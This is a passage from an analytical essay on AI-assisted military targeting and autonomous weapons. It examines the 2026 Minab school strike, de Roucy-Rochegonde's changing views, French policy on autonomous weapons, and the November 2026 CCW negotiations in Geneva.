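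On that first day, 28 February, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds. Accounts of the death toll differ. De Roucy-Rochegonde gives 168 dead, most of them schoolgirls. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. Lawfare puts the total at 175 or more. Erfan (2026), summarising a Bloomberg investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

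The error began with old data. The New York Times (2026) reported that a fence had separated the building from the neighbouring military base since some time between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed a sports field and pink and blue walls, and the watchtowers were gone. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target when it passed the data to Central Command, which was running the war. Officers there used the data to create the strike coordinates, according to Futurism's summary of the same reporting. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and the military's systems did not share information.

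De Roucy-Rochegonde cites Amnesty International's explanation that the intelligence was obsolete and that no AI program had identified it as such. She takes this as evidence of automation bias, in which trust in the machine replaces a check on reality. Amnesty's explanation does not show this, because an officer who trusted an old paper list would have hit the same building. To show automation bias, one would need to know that Maven recommended the school and that officers accepted it for that reason.

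In early reports, officials told *The New York Times* that the cause was ultimately "human error", and former military officials and people familiar with the campaign said the same in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Bloomberg's investigation, published in September after de Roucy-Rochegonde had finished her article, gave her argument more support. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, outdated images and staffing cuts. According to Erfan, the military had relied on the system for work that used to take human analysts hours. O'Connor, however, cites former officials who say that the AI systems used in the war largely worked as programmed, and that people may have been unable to keep up with them.

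The former officials and the investigators could both be right, because software can work as designed while an army uses it to replace checks the army still needs. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes a similar argument: AI turned the faulty intelligence into decisions faster and left fewer opportunities to verify it, though AI did not necessarily create that intelligence. That would be a failure of precaution. It would be automation bias only if the officers had a real chance to examine the target and deferred to Maven instead, and the public evidence does not show whether they did.

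Speed is also a weaker excuse here than it was for Lavender. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people can work at once. The school was a fixed building that had been separate from the base for about a decade, so someone could have compared the target list with recent satellite images before the war began.

On these facts, some of de Roucy-Rochegonde's four candidates could answer for the strike. The algorithm cannot, and no published evidence shows that the engineer's model malfunctioned. But the data supplier was an American intelligence agency with identifiable staff, and the officers who approved the strike had a duty to verify the target. She leaves out the commanders who set the pace, the officials who cut the staff responsible for protecting civilians, and the American state. Responsibility at Minab looks diluted among many people, as she writes at the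 end of her article.

It is unclear whether any of them will answer for the strike. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, and an official told CNN that the military then needed to look further because the failures went back years. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). According to Erfan, the Pentagon had still not released its review by 20 September. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court, and no American rule requires an independent audit or a public account after a strike like this one. The Pentagon may already know who missed the analyst's note and who approved the target, but it has not told the public.

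## Between a ban and free development

The law of war applies to every weapon, but states disagree about whether autonomous weapons need their own rules. They discuss this mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. According to *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (2016), an essay on the talks, France initiated and chaired the first expert meeting in 2014. The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

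### The case for a ban

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 185 organisations that Human Rights Watch helped to found, wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons and requires meaningful human control over the use of force. Much of the opposition comes from "moral repugnance" at machines deciding who lives and who dies, as Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch puts it in ActuIA's *Report calls for new treaty to protect people from killer robots*. In a September 2026 appeal to the General Assembly, quoted in Ifri's *« Robots tueurs »* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres similarly asked states to promise never to entrust life-or-death decisions to machines.

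This objection does not depend on how often a machine makes mistakes, so it would apply even to a weapon that never hit a civilian. For the same reason, it is unlikely to persuade anyone who judges weapons by how many people they wrongly kill.

The ICRC (2026) made a more practical argument about timing in a paper for the November 2026 conference, warning that the risks would be much harder to control once armies had deployed these weapons widely. Campaigners have said for years that time was short. In *Pourquoi la France doit s'opposer au développement des robots tueurs* (2018), Stop Killer Robots accepted that nobody had yet developed fully autonomous weapons but thought they could appear within a few years. That forecast has held up better than de Roucy-Rochegonde's date of 2040, which means that a preventive ban may already be late.

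Opponents of autonomous weapons also fear that they make war easier to wage and therefore more likely. In 2022 de Rochegonde replied that people had said the same about armed drones, which had not radically changed how wars start. She cited the strategist Colin Gray, who argued that military capabilities change a commander's options but do not create conflict. Her answer is fair for major wars but weaker for small strikes, which a government may order more readily when none of its own soldiers are at risk.

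### The case for developing them

Opponents of a ban argue that existing law is enough because the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution already cover any weapon. They also argue that a broad ban could outlaw systems that protect soldiers or civilians. Since 2012, a Pentagon directive has allowed even fully autonomous weapons if senior officials approve them. According to de Roucy-Rochegonde, the Pentagon reasoned that it could not send Americans to face enemy robots that might massacre them.

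Russian officials have made a similar case. De Roucy-Rochegonde reports that in 2020 Vitaly Davydov, a director at Russia's military research agency, said robots would gradually replace soldiers because they could act faster, more precisely and more selectively. If robots are more selective than soldiers, refusing the technology could lead to more civilian deaths, as Strawser also argues, but there is still little evidence of this greater selectivity.

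This camp's most persuasive argument is about competition. FMES (2025), a French strategic studies institute, asks how democracies can set ethical limits without naively letting rivals take a possibly decisive lead. De Rochegonde shared this worry in 2022, when she warned that diplomats who did not understand the technology might obstruct innovation, and noted that the European Union had excluded autonomous weapons from its defence research fund.

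But existing law leaves many questions open. Article 57 does not specify how long an officer must have to verify a target, or whether a drone may go on to attack after losing its radio link. States that consider the present rules sufficient can answer these questions however they like.

### Two tiers and the French line

Many diplomats favour a compromise between these positions, known as the two-tier approach. States would ban weapons that humans cannot control and would regulate the rest, for instance by limiting their targets, area and duration of operation. On Berthier's scale, the ban would cover L5 and the regulations L4 and perhaps L3. The campaigners' proposal also combines a ban with a duty of human control, so the disagreement is largely about where the ban should begin and whether the rules should be legally binding.

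Decision-support software fits neither tier easily, because it is not a weapon. A treaty could ban every L5 drone and still leave Lavender untouched.

France draws a similar line. It rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons (SALA) but allows lethal weapons that integrate some autonomy (SALIA) under strict conditions. The distinction comes from the armed forces ministry's Defence Ethics Committee, which in April 2021 found SALA "absolutely contrary" (translated) to the continuity of the chain of command. As de Roucy-Rochegonde describes them, SALIA may take over the decision to engage a target within limits of place, time, munitions and target type, but must stay subject to orders and counter-orders. French policy therefore does not require a person to approve every shot.

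The ministry's definition of SALA is very narrow. According to de Roucy-Rochegonde, it means weapons that can change their own rules for using lethal force, beyond the limits people first gave them. The drones reportedly tested near Chasiv Yar would not qualify, because they did what their programmers intended. They would not qualify as SALIA either, because without a link they could not receive a counter-order. The École de guerre économique defines SALA more broadly, as weapons that select and engage targets without sufficient human intervention, which would probably include these drones. France's refusal could therefore cover many weapons or almost none, depending on which definition it applies.

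De Rochegonde wrote that the distinction lets France "get round" (translated) ethical obstacles by treating SALA as the unacceptable case, and so take part in the technological race. She expected no SALA for many years, so refusing them seemed to deprive the army of very little.

The French army is due to have its first robotic combat unit, Pendragon, from summer 2027, with about 15 ground robots and 60 aerial drones. De Roucy-Rochegonde writes that they could carry out missions "in total autonomy" (translated). This will test the red line but not necessarily break it, since such missions might be reconnaissance. Her 2026 article does not raise the question. Some French legislators want firmer rules. According to Vie publique's *Systèmes d'armes autonomes* (2026), a resolution submitted in May 2026 calls for a binding treaty with both prohibitions and regulations, and for a common European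 position.

### From "fast follower" to regulation

In 2022 de Roucy-Rochegonde took a position between a ban and free development, though closer to free development. She wanted France to become the best "fast follower", the quickest and most effective country at adopting military autonomy behind the United States, China and Russia. To achieve this, she recommended more research with universities and companies, new training and doctrine, and a European industry with shared data and funding.

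She also called it imperative to respect the red line against fully autonomous weapons. Internationally, she supported France's "middle position" in favour of a political declaration. In a footnote she suggested a code of conduct like the Montreux Document, which sets out good practice for states that deal with private military companies. Such a text can establish expectations but creates no new legal duties.

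She criticized the language of the ban campaign. She wrote that science-fiction fantasies about a machine escaping control and turning on its inventor were inhibiting the debate. She advised the armed forces to avoid the word "autonomous" and called "lethal" counterproductive, partly because the weapons would mostly attack other machines. Her complaint applies to some newspaper headlines but not to the campaign's main argument. Stop Killer Robots defined its target as a weapon that chooses and attacks without human control, and a drone can do that while working exactly as programmed.

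Two years later, Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde wrote that states must regulate military uses of AI to stop a spiral in which people have only seconds to decide whether to fire. They called Israel's bet on AI in Gaza disastrous, and their account contradicts the idea that AI makes war cleaner. They also asked for broader regulation than a code of conduct for fully autonomous weapons, which would not have covered Lavender.

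### Does AI change the nature of war?

The 2026 article addresses a debate that goes back to Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*, and makes no recommendation about a treaty or a ban. Clausewitz's followers distinguish the nature of war from its character. They hold that war is by nature an act of violence that serves a political purpose amid chance and "friction", the difficulties that upset every plan. Its character is the way people fight in a given period, which changes with their weapons.

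De Roucy-Rochegonde fairly presents the case for continuity in warfare. The front in Ukraine, with its trenches and artillery duels, resembles the Somme. Weapons have been moving fighters further from their victims since the sling and the bow. Humans still formally decide to strike, and AI plays no part in the political choice to go to war.

She argues that AI changes war by changing the people who wage it. Clausewitz defined war as an act of human will, so in her view war changes when that will changes. She describes people whose judgment erodes as their power grows and whose will is reduced to approving what a system proposes. She also argues that soldiers are morally permitted to kill because they risk being killed themselves, and that robots would end this equality.

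De Roucy-Rochegonde's argument does not quite establish that AI changes the nature of war as Clausewitz understood it. An officer who approves targets carelessly still wants to win, and the government that gave the orders still has a political purpose. AI would have to remove one of these to change war's nature. Her evidence concerns a narrower problem, the loss of judgment in choosing targets, and the experiments on automation bias only partly support even that claim.

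Her reasoning would also apply to many earlier changes, such as gunpowder and nuclear weapons, which changed the people who used them too. Yet she suggests that war may be undergoing a metamorphosis for the first time in history. The equality of risk had broken down before AI, since the pilot of a remote-controlled drone can kill from another continent in complete safety.

She also suggests that algorithmic planning is hard to reconcile with uncertainty, which Clausewitz thought inseparable from war. In 2022 she quoted the view that no technology can "dispel the fog of war" (translated). The earlier view fits Minab better, since an army with enormous amounts of data still struck a school.

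Some of her evidence concerns who takes part in war. Ten non-state armed groups had access to armed drones in 2010, while 469 used drones in attacks in 2025. She presents this as the spread of AI-enhanced weapons, but the figures cover drones in general, many of which may have no AI. She also discusses Anthropic, the American AI company that the Pentagon labelled a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after a dispute over military uses of its models. She writes that the company had in effect vetoed a state's use of a military capability. That is a real change in who holds power, although the government still has considerable power over a supplier it can punish in this way.

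### Audience or events

Between 2022 and 2026, de Roucy-Rochegonde consistently argued that people should keep the decision to kill, worried about opaque systems and excessive trust in them, and warned that cheap technology would reach armed groups. Her view of the main danger changed most. In 2022 she was mainly concerned that France would fall behind less scrupulous enemies, but by 2026 her main concern was the effect of AI on any army that uses it, including those of democracies.

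Her audience explains part of this. She wrote the 2022 study for the French armed forces, under a contract that, according to Ifri's *Observatory on Future Conflicts*, aims to give them independent insight and recommendations for adapting their capabilities. A study for that client was more likely to explain how to acquire the technology than to conclude that France should do without it. The study states that its opinions are the author's own, and nothing suggests that the armed forces dictated them. She published the later articles in Ifri's journal, *Politique étrangère*, where she did not have to advise the armed forces on what to acquire.

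Events explain more of the change in her fears. The Lavender investigation in 2024 and the strike on Minab in 2026 both drew attention to decision-support software, which her 2022 study had set aside. Her new fear also conflicts with her earlier advice to be a fast follower. If AI weakens the judgment of the officers who use it, a fast follower will suffer the damage sooner than a slow one. The 2026 article neither repeats the advice nor withdraws it.

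### Geneva, November 2026

The CCW holds a review conference about every five years. In December 2021, states at the conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, and Bannenberg (2022), in *Encadrement des robots tueurs*, asked whether its supporters should negotiate elsewhere. The next conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Guterres had set the end of that year as the deadline for starting negotiations.

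Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says this effort fell short. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report.

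Russia did the most to slow the talks. Its objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and delegates then spent hours on the last night arguing over a few words. They finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November, a day late. The states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be legally binding.

The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called this a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse", which seems about right. States now have a task and a date, which they did not have after 2021. But the consensus rule still applies, so Russia or the United States can block a binding text in 2028 as easily as in 2026. The most likely successful outcome is therefore a non-binding text, close to the political declaration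 that de Rochegonde recommended in 2022.

Some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside the current UN framework, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines used such a process in the 1990s and had a treaty by 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be stricter than anything the CCW will produce, but the same three countries would probably not join.

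### Objections to a middle course

Supporters of a ban can object that a middle course lets the weapons spread. An army that develops SALIA pays for the target recognition and navigation that a fully autonomous weapon also needs, and removing the human may then take only a change of software. De Rochegonde described part of this risk in 2022, writing that terrorists might steal an autonomous system and reprogram it, though she thought this would be difficult. A non-binding declaration would do little to prevent the weapons from spreading. A ban would make it harder for companies to sell finished weapons openly, but it would not stop the spread entirely, because civilian drones and image-recognition software would stay on sale.

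Supporters of development object that rules restrain only the states that follow them. A state could easily cheat, because an inspector who examines a drone cannot tell whether its owner will let it attack after the link fails. In 2022, de Roucy-Rochegonde answered that France should develop SALIA and electronic countermeasures to fight an enemy's SALA. That works only if SALIA can compete with SALA, and jamming puts them at a disadvantage. A weapon that must remain subject to counter-orders has to stop or turn back when it loses contact, while a SALA can continue. The war in Ukraine has therefore made the red line harder to keep.

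The objection is much weaker for the software that worries her most, since an army loses little by checking fixed targets before it strikes. France could require such checks without waiting for an agreement in Geneva.
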